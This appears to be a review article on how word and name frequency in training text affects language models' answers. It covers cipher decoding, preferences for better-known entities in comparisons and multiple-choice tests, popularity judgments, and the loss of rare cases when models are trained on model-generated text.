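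*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) tried to separate the effects of answer probability, calculation and practice. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B, all post-trained, decoded seven-letter strings one letter at a time, moving each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The answers ranged from words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". GPT-4's accuracy varied from 26% to 70% depending on how probable the answer was. Accuracy also generally fell as the shift grew, but it rose again between 20 and 25, where counting the other way around the alphabet takes fewer steps. This pattern suggests that the models do calculate, with some errors at each step. Accuracy also peaked at a shift of 13, which suggests practice with that shift, since it takes the most steps in either direction. GPT-4 was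 almost perfect on an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters, so it could do the arithmetic.

*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) reports that GPT-4o also decoded real words much better than nonsense. It decoded all the real-word messages with a shift of 3 and 68% with a shift of 9, compared with 28% and 32% of the nonsense messages. If practice had improved its letter-by-letter decoding with a shift of 3, it should have decoded nonsense better with that shift too. Musawi and Lu suggest that the model had memorized the encoded forms of real words. Each condition had only 25 messages, so the small differences mean little.

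Both explanations fit the calculation for "own" and "owl". Practice strengthens the evidence from the letters, and the prior determines the answer when that evidence is too weak. To measure how much each contributes, researchers would have to train a model on ciphers in which rare words appear as often as common ones.

### What remains in reasoning models

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train its o1 model to reason in steps before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested a preview version from September 2024. Its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. On the original tests, o1 did almost as well on rare tasks as on common ones, but the gap returned on harder tests. For example, o1 was better at sorting words that all began with "i" into alphabetical order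 than into reverse alphabetical order.

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) suggests why training in reasoning helps so much with rare tasks. It describes models pretrained on multiplication problems, only some of which showed the working. When 10% or 25% of the problems did, the models' most probable answer was almost always wrong, but in some runs random sampling gave correct answers about as often as the training text had shown the working. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy from about zero to 100%, and the answers became longer. Pretraining had apparently taught the models the method, but they seldom used it because most of the training problems gave only the answer.

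The prior can also affect the result during reasoning, when a model may reject a correct answer because it looks implausible. In early 2025, Musawi and Lu found that QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, decoded none of their nonsense messages. It often treated its answer as a possible mistake because the text wasn't English, and it reached the length limit without settling on an answer. DeepSeek-R1 treated its answer as a possible mistake for the same reason, but it decoded the one nonsense message they tried. It failed all five attempts to encode that message's plain text.

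Newer models make few mistakes on short exact tasks if they reason first. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters correctly 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% of the time at a high reasoning level. On one item, GPT-5.4 went from 0 to 100 correct answers out of 100. Two reasoning models scored at least 96% on the exact mathematics questions in *General Decision Models* (2026). These results leave little room for a frequency effect on such tasks, but because neither study varied how common the correct answer was, they don't show that the prior toward common answers has disappeared.

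In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), models averaged 96% on standard probability exercises and 59% on counterintuitive ones. Reasoning before answering generally helped on the counterintuitive exercises. Some of the errors may come from familiar but wrong answers, although the study did not measure how often those answers appear in text.

The length of a model's reasoning can reveal differences in difficulty that accuracy no longer shows. o1 scored 100% at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% at the much rarer task of forming them from the second letters, but it used far more tokens on the rarer task.

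## Comparing two entities and choosing the better-known one

A language model asked which of two things is larger, older or richer can use the frequency heuristic, which means naming the one that appears more often in its training text, regardless of which quality is being compared. Researchers can test for this by choosing pairs in which the right answer is the name that appears less often.

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison in Language Models* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking a model whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil has about 15 times the area of France, but the pretraining text of OLMo-2, an open family of models, mentions France about 211 million times and Brazil about 67 million times. A model that picks the country mentioned more often answers "France", as does a model that always picks the country named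 first in the question, whereas a model that compares the areas answers "Brazil".

The frequency heuristic is a sensible way for a base model that has learned very little to predict the next word. Suppose that early in training a model has learned how common each country's name is but not how the question affects the answer. Its best prediction then gives each name a probability in proportion to its count, so "France" gets 76% of the two names' combined probability.

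### Telling three strategies apart

A single answer of "France" doesn't show which strategy produced it. Chan and colleagues therefore put each pair to a model in both orders and fitted a logistic regression to its choices:

P(model picks the first name) = σ(a + b · log(n₁/n₂) + c · log(v₁/v₂)).

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of times each name has appeared in training so far, v₁ and v₂ are the true values (the areas, in this example), and σ is the function that turns any number into a probability. Swapping the two names reverses the sign of both logarithms but leaves *a* unchanged, so *a* measures any preference for the first or second position.

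To measure how much each strategy matters, the team removed its term from the regression and measured how much less accurately the regression predicted the model's choices. They call this loss the drop-one accuracy. If the full regression predicts 80% of the choices, and only 65% without the frequency term, frequency has a drop-one accuracy of 15 points. The dominant strategy at any stage of training is the one with the highest drop-one accuracy.

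This measure is harder to interpret when two terms are correlated. Countries with more mentions also tend to be larger (the correlation is 0.62 on logarithmic scales), so removing one of these terms from the regression lets the other partly replace it. A model may therefore use a feature even if removing it causes only a small drop. The measure also shows only which features predict the answers, not what the network calculates.

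### Small models trained on controlled text

Chan and colleagues trained 163-million-parameter base models from scratch on two passes through about a billion tokens of OLMo-2's pretraining text. Models this small don't learn to compare areas from ordinary text, so the team mixed in synthetic sentences that name two countries and state which is larger, and varied their share of the training text.

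In every mixture, frequency dominated at first, but its influence peaked at step 200 and had faded by step 1,000. The number of synthetic task sentences in the text affected only what happened after that.

| Synthetic share of the text | What predicted the answers after the frequency phase |
|---|---|
| 0% or 0.01% | Position, until the end of training |
| 0.1% | Position, then true area from about step 2,500 |
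| 1% | True area, within the first 1,000 steps |

Chan and colleagues liken the jump between 0.01% and 0.1% to the cutoff that Gu and colleagues found for synthetic biographies. In a further run with 1% synthetic text, they left a fifth of the country pairs out of that text. True area came to predict the model's answers on the omitted pairs about as well as on the others, so the model had not just memorized each comparison. But it had seen every country in other pairs, which would be enough to learn a rough ranking.

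The team then changed how evenly the text mentioned the countries. In the ordinary mixture, the most common country appeared about 6,800 times as often as the least common. They cut this ratio to 11 by selecting different passages and spreading the synthetic sentences evenly across countries. The frequency phase nearly disappeared, and the model's answers followed true area earlier and more strongly than with any other mixture. Comparisons of gross domestic product showed the same pattern.

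Part of this result is nearly automatic, because counts can predict little if a model has seen every country about equally often. It is more informative that the model learns the right method earlier, since nothing in the measurement guarantees that. But choosing passages by the countries they mention also changes their subject matter, for example by leaving out many articles on American politics. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of equal frequency from the effect of different subject matter.

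For comparisons of birth years, unlike the others, the frequency phase depended more on how evenly the synthetic sentences mentioned each person than on the ordinary text. This may be because the ordinary text mentioned even the most common person fewer than 10,000 times, compared with 166,000 times for the most common country, so the synthetic sentences had more influence.

The heuristic also persists after it stops being dominant. Late in training on ordinary text, the small models were still more accurate when the right answer was the more frequent name.

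### The same order in OLMo-2

The OLMo-2 developers released partly trained versions of their base models, so Chan and colleagues could look for the same phases in models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters that were not trained on synthetic sentences. They used nine comparisons, including the populations of US states, the box office takings of films and the endowments of universities. They tested each in two directions, such as "larger" and "smaller", for a total of 18 variants.

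At the first public checkpoint of the 32B model, after 9 billion tokens, choosing the more frequent item was the dominant strategy in 15 of the 18 variants, including eight of the nine that ask for the smaller item, where that choice is usually wrong. Partial knowledge of the right answers would not produce that pattern. In most variants, choosing by position or by true value became dominant later, generally in that order, though the model skipped some phases.

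The 32B model preferred different positions in different tasks. At one stage, it named the person listed second in both orders for 72.5% of birth-year pairs. At another, it named the film listed first in both orders for 42% of box office pairs, and almost never named the film listed second in both orders.

Only the two largest models learned to compare the areas of countries. The 32B model did so after about 400 billion tokens and the 13B model after about a trillion. By the end of this stage of training, the 32B model was right 84.5% of the time and the 13B model 74.4%. The 7B model was right 64.7% of the time, although true area never helped to predict its answers. Its accuracy was 68% after 17 billion tokens, fell to 46% after 101 billion, and then partly recovered.

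This early accuracy is about what a model would get by always picking the country mentioned more often. If the logarithms of mentions and area are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.62, that shortcut is right in about 71% of pairs. Always picking the country in the same position is right in exactly half, because each pair appears in both orders. The 7B model probably switched from the first shortcut to the second, though a developer who looked only at the scores might conclude that it had known some geography and forgotten it.

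The controlled runs support a causal claim about models with 163 million parameters, but the evidence for OLMo-2 is correlational, since nobody has retrained a 32B model on text that mentions all countries equally often. The first public checkpoints also come too late to show how the frequency phase begins, so Chan and colleagues repeated the first 1,000 steps of the 1B model's training. Frequency dominated in seven of the nine tasks at every check from step 200 onward. True value was slightly ahead in the other two, which they attribute to noise.

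### When fame is a good guide

People use a similar shortcut when they recognize only one of two cities, often inferring that it is the larger one. *The recognition heuristic* (Goldstein, 2023) reviews considerable evidence that many people do this consistently, even when other information points the other way. The human shortcut requires that one name be unfamiliar, whereas a model has usually seen both names and has to compare their frequencies, such as 211 million mentions against 67 million. The accuracy of both shortcuts depends on how strongly fame correlates with the quantity being compared.

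*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) calculates how often the more popular of two items, measured by page views, also has the higher value. The better-known country has the larger population in 68% of the paper's pairs. The figure is 65% for stadium capacity, 61% for river length, 56% for mountain height and 50% for building height, which is no better than chance. It is only 24% for the atomic numbers of chemical elements, because the familiar elements, such as hydrogen, carbon and oxygen, are mostly light.

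A model that knows little about populations therefore benefits from taking fame into account. The 68% figure gives odds of about 2 to 1 for the better-known country. As with the coded words "own" and "owl", these odds combine with the model's other evidence if the two are independent. Fame should then outweigh evidence of 1.5 to 1 for the lesser-known country, but not 20 to 1.

A model that follows the heuristic regardless of what else it has learned will make systematic errors. If it always named the better-known country, it would score 68% on Lehmann and colleagues' population questions, but it would miss every pair in which the lesser-known country has more people. If the question asked for the smaller population, its score would fall to 32%. Comparing its answers with those of other models would probably not reveal these errors, because names that are rare in one large collection of text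 tend to be rare in others, so a majority vote among several models could also choose the better-known country every time.

### Numbers that models can state but don't use

Lehmann and colleagues also tested whether models use the facts they have when comparing things. They asked ten post-trained models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, for individual numbers, such as the lengths of the Danube and the Nile, and separately asked which river is longer. They covered ten kinds of quantity and phrased each comparison in 12 ways.

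On average, every model would have been more accurate if it had chosen the item for which it gave the larger number. The smallest models barely beat chance when comparing two items directly. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave numbers that ranked the pairs more accurately than those of much larger models, but they did worse than those models in direct comparisons.

The scoring somewhat favored the numerical answers. For each item, the researchers took the most confident of three numerical answers, and when an answer contained several numbers, they used the one closest to the truth. But this can't explain the whole gap, because swapping the two names also changed many of the models' choices.

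To separate the influences on these choices, Lehmann and colleagues built a set of questions in which the more popular item was the right answer half the time, the right answer came first half the time, and the questions were balanced across every combination of such cues. They divided a model's accuracy when a cue pointed to the right answer by its accuracy when the cue pointed to the wrong one. For popularity, this ratio was between about 1.1 and 1.25. A model with a ratio of 1.25 could, for example, be 75% accurate when the more popular item is right and 60% accurate when it is wrong.

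The order of the names had the largest effect of any surface cue, with a ratio of almost 2 for the smallest Qwen3 model. Having the right numbers mattered more in larger models, where the ratio reached about 1.5. Three of the ten models were post-trained versions of OLMo-2, and the 7B version depended especially heavily on order. Its base model had ended the first stage of pretraining in the position phase on country areas, so this reliance on order may have persisted through post-training, although the questions in the two studies covered different subjects.

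The 32B models tended to follow their own numbers when the two numbers were far apart and fairly accurate, and to follow popularity, order or word associations when the numbers were unreliable. The 1B models showed almost no such pattern. This suggests that the larger models use fame more as a fallback, which is roughly the strategy that follows from the odds calculation.

Letting the Qwen3 models reason before answering raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 points and made the effects of popularity, order and word associations negligible in the two larger models. The models did not always reason from the numbers they gave when asked directly. Asked directly, Qwen3-32B gave the height of Mount Davis as 2,160 meters and that of Grand Colombier as 1,686 meters, which would make Grand Colombier the lower one. While reasoning, it put them at 1,482 and 1,547 meters and correctly chose Mount Davis as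 the lower one, though Mount Davis is actually 979 meters high.

Newer assistants have the same difficulty with facts about people. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, described a scientist in terms that fit two similar candidates, added one fact that ruled out one of them, and asked which candidate the description matched. They also asked two direct questions about the deciding fact. At a low reasoning level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered both questions correctly for 76% of the items but still named the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. At a high reasoning level, it named the wrong scientist in 2.6% of the cases where it answered both correctly. When the prompt included profiles of both candidates, no model was wrong more than 3.4% of the time.

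### Famous wrong answers in multiple-choice tests

Multiple-choice questions create more opportunities for fame to mislead a model, because the question writer can choose wrong answers that are more famous than the right one. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) wrote several versions of 12,210 questions, keeping the right answer fixed and varying the fame of the wrong ones, as measured by Wikipedia page views. They tested 22 open models, some base and some post-trained. In one case, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois, the most famous option, instead of the correct answer, Marie de' Medici.

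Their main test is a "popular trap", in which all three wrong options are more famous than the right one. They report that choosing a popular option has a strong negative correlation with being right (−0.89 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite), and that 99.8% of errors on questions a model could answer without options went to a more famous name. Both results follow largely from the design, because even a model that picks at random can only make an error by choosing a more famous name.

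Accuracy is a fairer test. If models tend to choose famous options, their accuracy should be lower in the trap and higher when the wrong options are obscure. The table shows average accuracy across all 22 models and four question sets.

| Wrong options | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 42.5% |
| Three famous ones (the trap) | 43.8% |
| One very famous, two moderately famous | 40.1% |
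| All less famous than the right answer | 43.3% |

Using world-famous names as wrong options did not lower accuracy at all. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that these names are often easy to rule out because they have little to do with the question. This could hide a real tendency to choose famous names, but the averages provide no evidence of one. The comparison with obscure options is also less clear, because the team reused the random version of a question whenever they lacked suitable candidates.

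They also point out that for 29% of the errors in the trap, the same model got the question right when the wrong options were obscure. But their averages imply that the opposite happened about as often, with about 16% of answers wrong only in the trap and about 17% wrong only with obscure options. One would expect such changes if models are unsure and any new set of options can tip the answer.

It is also unclear whether the models were passing over answers they knew. On one collection of questions, Gemma-2-9B scored 33.6% in the trap overall and 33.5% on the questions it had already answered correctly without options. The multiple-choice format, rather than fame, seems to have caused its errors.

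The results for commercial assistants are weak support for the claim, because the figures reported for Claude Sonnet 4.5 contradict each other. It scored 65.1% with random options, 58.7% in the trap and 67.3% with obscure options, as a preference for fame would predict. But it also reportedly chose one of the two most famous options in the trap 50.5% of the time. Both of those options are always wrong there, so its error rate should be at least 50.5%, but its score implies only 41.3%.

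Abdallah and colleagues also propose a correction that lowers the probability of famous options. It raised average accuracy in the trap from 43.8% to 75.8%, but always picking the least famous name would score 100% there without reading the question. With random options, accuracy rose by 7.2 points, partly because most of the right answers in the question set are obscure.

Hu and colleagues found that all of their model settings made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two, the opposite of a bias toward fame. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a low reasoning level, the error rate was 17% in those cases and 34% in the others. One likely reason is that models know more about famous people, including the facts that rule them out. Frequency can thus make a model more likely to choose a well-known name, but it can also give the model the knowledge to reject that name.

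### Popularity judgments and exposure

Another way to look for the influence of frequency is to ask a model which of two things is more popular. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, did this with two OLMo 3 models, whose 7.4 trillion tokens of training text are public. They counted how often the text mentions each of 25,000 people, places, organizations, works of art and products by any unambiguous name. From each of the five types, they kept the 200 with the fewest mentions and the 200 with the most.

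The models scored each item's popularity from 0 to 1,000 and also compared the items in pairs. To turn the comparisons into a ranking, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, in which each item has a strength s and item i beats item j with probability sᵢ/(sᵢ + sⱼ). The table shows how closely the 32B model's rankings and a ranking by Wikipedia page views matched the ranking by number of mentions. A value of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

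| Ranking | All items | 200 least mentioned | 200 most mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, pairwise judgments | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 |
| Model, scores from 0 to 1,000 | 0.753 | 0.243 | 0.358 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |

Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' popularity judgments depend more on training text than on popularity in the outside world. The 0.795 correlation is less impressive than it looks, because the sample contains only very obscure and very famous items. A model that separated these two groups but ranked the items within each at random would still have a correlation of 0.75 with the number of mentions. The correlations within each group are a better guide, and the one for rarely mentioned items is weak, ranging from 0.14 for people to 0.48 for products.

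Showing that the models follow their training text more closely than they follow Wikipedia would require comparing the models' rankings directly with page views. The main results compare each ranking only with the number of mentions. If the correlations of 0.795 and 0.755 came from a single set of items, the correlation between the model's ranking and page views could be anything from about 0.2 to almost 1. The model might therefore agree with page views better than with its own training text.

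Both models were also instruction-tuned, so the results don't show what pretraining alone produces. The 32B model's pairwise judgments matched the number of mentions better than the 7B model's (0.795 against 0.737), but a larger model has presumably also learned more about how popular things are.

These results are hard to read as a bias because popularity is a factual matter, and how often people write about a singer is good evidence of how popular the singer is. A model that had learned the facts perfectly would rank famous singers above obscure ones, so its rankings would closely match the counts. A model's answer to "Which singer is more popular?" doesn't show which singer it would name if asked who sings better.

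## The loss of rare cases in models trained on model output

The frequency effects described so far start from a fixed body of text. But people publish what models write, and developers train later models on some of it, so one model's treatment of rare things can affect how rare they are in the next training set. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., *Nature*, 2024) uses the term model collapse for the damage that builds up over repeated rounds of training on model output. In early collapse, models lose information about rare cases. In late collapse, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually has much less variety.

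### Loss by repeated resampling

Chance alone can remove rare items, even if every model learns its training text perfectly. Suppose that a training text has N words and that a model learns exactly how often each word appears. The model then generates N words at random, and these become the next model's only training data. A word with a share of 1/N should appear once in the new text on average, but the probability that all N draws miss it is

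(1 − 1/N)^N ≈ 1/e ≈ 37%.

If they do, the next model gives the word zero probability, and under pure copying no later model can bring it back.

The word's expected share doesn't change, though. It has a 37% chance of not appearing, a 37% chance of appearing once, an 18% chance of appearing twice and an 8% chance of appearing more often, so its average count is exactly one. The process isn't biased against rare words. The shares of common words also drift by chance, but a rare word's share is much closer to zero, and once it reaches zero it stays there.

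The table shows the probability that a word has disappeared after repeated rounds.

| Expected appearances in the first sample | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

After ten rounds, the 16% of the rarest words that survive appear about six times each, so the average across all the rarest words, including the lost ones, stays at one. Averaging a word's share over many separate chains of models would therefore show no loss, even though each chain had lost most of its rarest words. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that collapse should be judged within a single chain, since developers can't afford to train many and average them.

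Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, tested this account on trigram models, which predict each word mainly from the two before it. Each chain of models started with 30,000 words and punctuation marks from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* or Melville's *Moby-Dick*. Le counted words outside the 1,000 most common as rare. After 12 rounds of training on model output alone, 20% of Darwin's rare words and 18% of Melville's remained. A calculation based only on resampling, with no adjustable parameters, gave the same percentages.

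Fresh human text stopped the decline. When 10% of each new training text came from Darwin's book, the share of rare words settled at 49%, and it settled at 75% with 30% fresh text and 86% with 50%. The 10% portion contained only 15% of the rare words by itself, so most of the 49% must have survived from earlier rounds. The numbers balance if copying preserves about 82% of the rare words each time:

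0.15 + 0.85 × 0.82 × 0.49 ≈ 0.49.

The first term is what the fresh text supplies, and the second is what copying preserves of the rest.

### Imperfect fitting and low temperature

Neural networks don't learn frequencies exactly, and their errors can slow the loss or speed it up. A network that generalizes may give some probability to a sentence it has never seen, so a lost sentence can return. But it may also produce nonsense, which the next model learns as if it were real text. If networks consistently underestimate rare items, the expected share of those items also falls. The models trained on an artificial language, for example, underestimated rare sentences after a single round. If each model gave a rare item 80% of its share in the training text, about 11% of the original share would remain after ten rounds.

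Earlier training can also help preserve rare words. Le repeated the experiment with OPT-125m, a base model with 125 million parameters, and fine-tuned it from its original pretrained parameters in every round. After ten rounds without fresh text, 59% of the rare words remained, whereas resampling alone would have left 33%. This is probably because the model had already learned many of these words in pretraining and kept reintroducing them.

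Sampling at a low temperature also makes rare words rarer. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds between two words. If a common word is nine times as probable as a rare alternative, and every model learns its training text perfectly, the odds become 81 to 1 after one round and 6,561 to 1 after two. Unlike pure resampling, this lowers the rare word's share on average, and a larger sample doesn't prevent it.

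Filtering model output for plausible text has a similar effect. When Le kept the generated text that looked most likely when judged against a separate human sample, only 2% of Darwin's rare words survived 12 rounds, compared with 20% with random selection. A filter that favored rare words preserved 56% of them, but those models became worse at predicting human text.

Variety can also disappear without any retraining. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had assistants rephrase a sentence 50 times, using each answer as the next input. When the assistants always output the most probable token, they usually ended up repeating a short cycle of sentences. One version of Qwen2.5 alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue." Random sampling produced many more distinct sentences.

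### The experiment in *Nature*

Shumailov and colleagues prove that if each generation trains only on the previous generation's output, models that exactly copy the frequencies in their training data eventually produce only one item. The chance that a given item is the one left equals its share of the original data. They also prove that if a normal distribution is repeatedly fitted to a fixed number of samples from the previous fit, its variance shrinks to zero.

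In their language model experiment, they fine-tuned OPT-125m on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They gave the model each 64-token block of the articles and had it write the next 64 tokens, which produced an artificial dataset of the same size. They then fine-tuned the next model on this dataset and repeated the process for several generations. They measured each model's perplexity on real articles. A perplexity of 34 means that a model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real articles.

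When the later generations trained only on model output, performance got worse "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This could mean that perplexity rose from 20 to 28 or by 20 to 28 points. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes the curves in an earlier version of the paper as leveling off 12.5% to 50% above the first model, which fits the first reading better. When each new training set included a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly. But these models also trained for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the original data.

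Le's experiment with OPT-125m allows a cleaner comparison because it varied only the share of fresh text. Perplexity rose from 47 to 102 after ten rounds without fresh text, but leveled off at 68 with 10% fresh text, 56 with 30% and 52 with 50%.

Shumailov and colleagues also found that later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but also more strange passages that the first model would almost never have produced. For example, when given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation generated text about jackrabbits with tails of various colors.

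The experiment shows that a language model can deteriorate in this way, but it doesn't cleanly test resampling. The models generated text by beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random, so rare continuations were at a disadvantage from the start. The setup also limited the deterioration somewhat, because each generation began from a pretrained model and wrote its text in response to real articles. Perplexity is an average, so it doesn't show which rare words or facts disappeared.

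### Replacing data or accumulating it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that new text on the internet doesn't delete the old. They trained small base models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. After training each model, they either replaced the training data with the model's output or added the output to all the data collected so far. The table shows the loss on held-out stories, where lower is better.

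| Model | First generation | Fourth, data replaced | Fourth, data accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 2.39 | 1.74 |
| The same model, sampled at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 5.82 | 1.75 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 2.23 | 1.59 |

By the tenth generation, the loss with replaced data reached 2.91 at the normal temperature and 9.85 at the low one. The models with accumulated data also trained on more text and for more steps, which probably explains why they improved. But keeping the original stories also matters, because when the small GPT-2 model trained on an equally large set written entirely by its predecessor, its loss still rose to 2.18 by the fourth generation.

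Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast in linear regression, where they could calculate the error exactly. If C is the error of the first model, the error after n generations is

C × n with replaced data, and

C × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) with accumulated data.

After 100 generations, the error is 100 times C in the first case and 1.63 times C in the second, where data accumulate and the error never exceeds about 1.645 times C. The i-th generation's data make up only 1/i of the accumulated total, so their noise adds only 1/i² to the squared error. In *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) proved that similarly simple models collapse in almost every chain unless the data grow fast enough or developers keep the old data.

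The benefit of accumulating data depends on how people produce and select the new data. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, accumulation prevents collapse even as the human share of the data approaches zero. It also constructs cases outside those assumptions in which collapse is arbitrarily fast. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, consider a hospital or bank that keeps only synthetic data similar to its own small set of records. They prove that, for normal distributions, repeatedly selecting data close to a fixed target shrinks the variance to zero even if nobody deletes any data.

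Accumulation also protects rare items less than it protects the average. Suppose a word appears once in the original N words and each round adds N more, drawn at random from everything collected so far. The word can't disappear from the collection, but after ten rounds there is a 5% chance that no model has repeated it, in which case its share has fallen to an eleventh of what it was. If the models sample at a low temperature and hardly ever produce rare words, this becomes the usual outcome. A developer who then trains on only part of the collection may miss the word.

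Average loss could stay stable even as rare cases disappear. TinyStories is also a poor test of rare knowledge, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories at the reading level of a young child. Gerstgrasser and colleagues did find that detail was lost in a separate experiment with images of faces. Models trained on accumulated data still produced varied faces but no longer seemed to generate glasses or accessories. They could still reproduce the glasses in a photograph, so they had kept the ability but seldom used it.

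### What counts as collapse

Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. Under one, any increase in average error counts as collapse. Others require the error to grow without limit, variety to shrink to nothing, or rare data to disappear. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then leveled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same curve as evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse.

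Schaeffer and colleagues consider the most alarming experiments unrealistic, because developers don't discard their human text and train only on the latest model's output. They also calculate that the expected number of rounds of exact copying needed to reduce everything to one item is proportional to the sample size times the entropy of the original data. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse.

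That calculation doesn't apply to rare items. In the same mathematical model, an item expected to appear once in the sample has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first round, however large the sample is. A larger sample only lowers the frequency at which an item faces this risk.

The two sides agree more about rare cases than the dispute suggests. In their review of the field, Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic rise in average error, but they do expect models to lose some of the tail of the real data, and they say nobody knows how much or how quickly. They note that the theory comparing replacement with accumulation concerns average error and hasn't been extended to the loss of rare data. Schaeffer also co-wrote the accumulation study, so the review is not an independent check on it, but the review's concessions about rare data go against its general argument.

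### How coarse counts hide the loss

Even a direct count of rare items can miss the damage if the categories are too broad. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) showed this in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, using an image model trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing and accessories. They used a mixture of 80% T-shirts and 20% bags. Each round's training set combined 72 fresh real images with 56 generated by the previous model. In one version, they added random noise to the model's internal codes for the generated images, which distorted them slightly.

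A classifier labeled each image as a T-shirt or a bag and scored how strongly it resembled a bag. Zhang and colleagues defined typical bags as those scoring at least as high as the median real bag. After six rounds with noise, the classifier still labeled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the share of typical bags had fallen to 57% of its level in the real data, compared with 82% without noise.

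The total stayed steady because images moved in both directions. The table shows the average effect of the noise on the 56 images in each round.

| Share of the generated images | Before noise | After noise |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as bags | 21.8% | 24.0% |
| Typical bags | 6.5% | 2.8% |

The noise turned some T-shirts into images that the classifier took for bags. Because there were so many more T-shirts than bags, even a small fraction of them could outnumber the bags that the classifier took for T-shirts. The noise also made many typical bags look odd, but they still counted as bags. Anyone who tracked only the number of bags would have concluded that the rare category was growing.

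These are tiny training sets of simple images, and the researchers chose the noise, so the numbers can't be used to estimate how fast a language model would lose rare cases. But the counting problem isn't specific to images. The number of web pages in a small language could stay constant while pages translated from English replaced those with local idioms. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) reports a related result for another kind of image generator. Stopping the generation process slightly early, which is standard practice, leaves a little blur in each round. As the blur accumulates, fine structure fades faster than coarse structure, even if the learning is perfect.

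*Position* (2026), a position paper on languages with little written text, argues that the likely danger is narrow models, not models that produce gibberish. It also warns that filters meant to remove synthetic text may remove authentic but unusual writing. Le's results with filters make this plausible, although those experiments used ordinary English books.

### Model text on the real web

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best estimate of how much model text the web contains. The study sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for pretraining, and corrected for errors in AI-text detection. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that a model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year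 after that.

The share was 11.6% on the most widely linked sites and 27.5% on the least linked, which include small businesses, local organizations and personal pages. This matters for rare knowledge because an obscure fact may appear only on such a site. But when the owner of a small shop has an assistant write a page about the shop, the owner also supplies facts that no model had learned, so the page adds to the record of rare facts even though its wording comes from a model. Model text on the web therefore differs from the output of a model sampling without human input, which is what most of the experiments used.

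Other features of the web make the loss of rare cases worse than in those experiments. Most model-written text on the web presumably comes from assistants, and Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning can make a model's text more predictable than human writing, much as a low temperature does. Using several assistants may not restore the lost variety if they tend to give the same answers. Le adds that people who ask a model instead of finding something out themselves have less new information to publish, so the supply of fresh text may shrink.

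The estimate also doesn't measure how much model text is in any actual pretraining set. It counts pages before developers filter them, remove duplicates and weight each source, and it counts a page in full even if a model edited only part of it. Developers still have archives of text from before 2022.

Simple dilution probably has only a small effect for now. If the 24% of pages were all model text, were as long as the others and never mentioned a certain rare fact, the fact's share of the text would be about a quarter lower than on the human pages alone. That is small compared with the variation among the trivia questions, which had from about ten supporting documents to more than 100,000. A drop of a quarter would matter most for facts just above the frequency at which a model begins to learn them, where Gu and colleagues found a sharp cutoff.

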